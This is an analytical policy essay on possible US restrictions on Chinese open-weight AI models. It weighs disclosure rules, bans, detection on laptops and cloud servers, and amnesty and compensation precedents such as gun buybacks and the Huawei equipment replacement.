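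Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder approach, which would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The aim was to discourage its use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters couldn't establish whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb replied that it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through American service providers. The Chinese embassy objected to "politicizing" trade and technology.

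Disclosure would help with a later withdrawal because officials would know which companies to contact. Its effect on security is less certain, since a company that runs Qwen carefully on its own servers would have to make the same statement as one that runs it badly.

Congress has already ordered some removals. Under section 1532, the Secretary of Defense had 30 days to require the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems and devices. Contractors may not use it on defence contracts but can use it for other work. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing, military operations and essential functions. This kind of removal is relatively easy because the government owns the computers and can search them without asking a judge.

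The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would extend the ban to the whole federal government. Zhou reports that agencies would have to remove covered models and stop buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's section 1651 would apply only to the Defense Department and would name ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

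A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 went much further. It would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Downloading R1 from a Chinese server could have counted as importing it. But the bill didn't make possession itself a crime, so someone who had downloaded R1 earlier could have kept it.

In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026), Uren expected the administration to put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. According to Zhou, by October it had not listed any over the alleged copying of American models. A listing would make it harder for the companies to buy American chips but wouldn't stop Americans from using models they had already downloaded. Uren also reported that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions, which might cut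 American users off from new versions but would leave them with the old ones.

### Arguments over a wider ban

Supporters of a wider ban can accept that it would miss many private copies. A ban on supplying and using the models commercially would still apply to hubs, cloud companies and businesses, which account for much of the use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter could stop offering them in a day, and Airbnb would lose its Chinese models if its American service providers had to switch them off.

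Critics reply that licensing would affect who uses a dangerous capability more than whether it exists. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls the capability or "only controls who can use it easily". Supporters could answer that making misuse harder still helps, because many criminals are lazy or unskilled. That argument is reasonable for models that need a data centre, but weaker for models that run on a laptop.

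An American ban would also leave foreign attackers with the same models, while the people defending American hospitals and banks would need licences to study them. A small security company might wait months for a licence. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A licence that took six months could arrive after the model had become obsolete. Licensing could also prevent university researchers from freely repeating one another's experiments.

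Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights and selling the services around them. If so, a cheaper American model might win back more users than a ban. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures would give businesses a reason to switch, but not criminals who chose a model for its hacking ability.

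The case for a ban is strongest where one organisation controls many computers or handles something critical, such as a power grid. A ban on private possession would add much less security, because the people most likely to misuse a model are the least likely to delete it.

### Finding a model on a laptop and in a data centre

A model's size largely determines where it can run. Its file size in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. DeepSeek's full R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it takes up about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each, or 336 at four. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, needs only about four gigabytes, less than many video games.

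| | Home laptop | Laptop managed by an employer | Rented servers in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could look for the model? | Police, usually with a warrant | The employer's technical staff | The cloud company, if its contract or the law allows |
| What can they notice first? | Almost nothing if the laptop is offline | Large downloads and installed programs | The customer's name, payments and choice of chips |
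| What could hide the model? | Encryption or a copy on another disk | Use of a private device | Encryption or a move to a foreign cloud |

A cloud company can easily stop offering a model listed in its catalogue. It is harder to find a copy that a customer has installed on rented servers, because the company doesn't normally look at customers' files. Electricity use is little help, because a server with eight advanced chips may draw about ten kilowatts whether it is running R1, an unlisted model or a weather forecast.

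A law could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent many chips, keep records and scan for listed files. The scan would need to recognise altered weights, and customers with confidential data would object. Even so, an inspector would know which companies to visit and could fine those that refused to cooperate, but could not do the same for every household with a laptop.

### Amnesties and compensation

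A new ban would make criminals of people who had obtained a model lawfully unless it gave them time to comply. When governments have banned guns, they have often declared an amnesty during which owners could hand them in without prosecution, and have sometimes paid for them. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997, after a mass shooting, and funded the purchases with a temporary tax.

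A similar buyback in New Zealand in 2019 collected around 60,000 guns in about five months at a cost of roughly NZ$120 million. Estimates of how many newly banned guns people owned had ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so nobody could tell whether the buyback had collected nearly all of them or only a quarter. A government that banned an AI model would know even less about how many copies existed.

A gun buyback works because the owner no longer has the gun afterwards. But someone could sell the government a weights file and keep another copy, or make a thousand copies and ask to be paid for each one. It would make more sense to pay organisations what it costs them to replace the model in their work. An amnesty could still help if holders had to say where they got the file and whom they gave it to, because officials could use the answers to find other copies.

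The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to raisins that a federal programme required growers to hand over. But in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court had held that a state could ban making alcohol without compensating a brewer, because preventing harmful uses of property isn't the same as taking it for the public.

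Courts have mostly treated bans on dangerous objects the way they treated the ban in *Mugler*. In December 2018 the federal government ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, to destroy or surrender them by the following March without compensation. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claims in 2021. It reasoned that Congress had banned machine guns long before and had let an agency decide what counted as one, so the owners had always risked losing their bump stocks. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in a separate case that bump stocks weren't machine guns, but by then some owners had obeyed the order and destroyed theirs.

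People who had downloaded an AI model could argue that no earlier law had warned them of a ban, which would give them a somewhat stronger claim to compensation. They might still receive very little, because courts normally award an object's market value and don't cover the owner's wider business losses. Anyone can download Qwen 3 for free, so its market value is close to zero, even if a hospital has spent a year building its records system around it. A version that the hospital had trained on its own records would be worth more.

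Congress can choose to pay more than the Constitution requires, and it did so for Huawei equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, threatened American networks. In 2020 Congress ordered smaller phone companies to remove it and provided $1.9 billion to reimburse them. The approved costs came to almost $5 billion, so companies could at first recover only about 40% of those costs. Congress added $3.08 billion in December 2024. In the meantime, the regulator repeatedly extended the deadlines, and some rural companies warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks.

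Replacing an AI model doesn't require work on towers, as replacing Huawei equipment did, but the House committees still don't expect it to be quick. In their foreword, the chairmen warn that replacing a model's derivatives can take months. According to Smalley, the report also warns that removing Chinese models after they have become established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. A company would have to find every product that contains the model, choose a replacement and test it. A bill of materials would make the search faster. Congress could also learn from the Huawei programme by providing the money before the deadline, so that a small hospital wouldn't have to choose between breaking the law and switching off a system it depends on.
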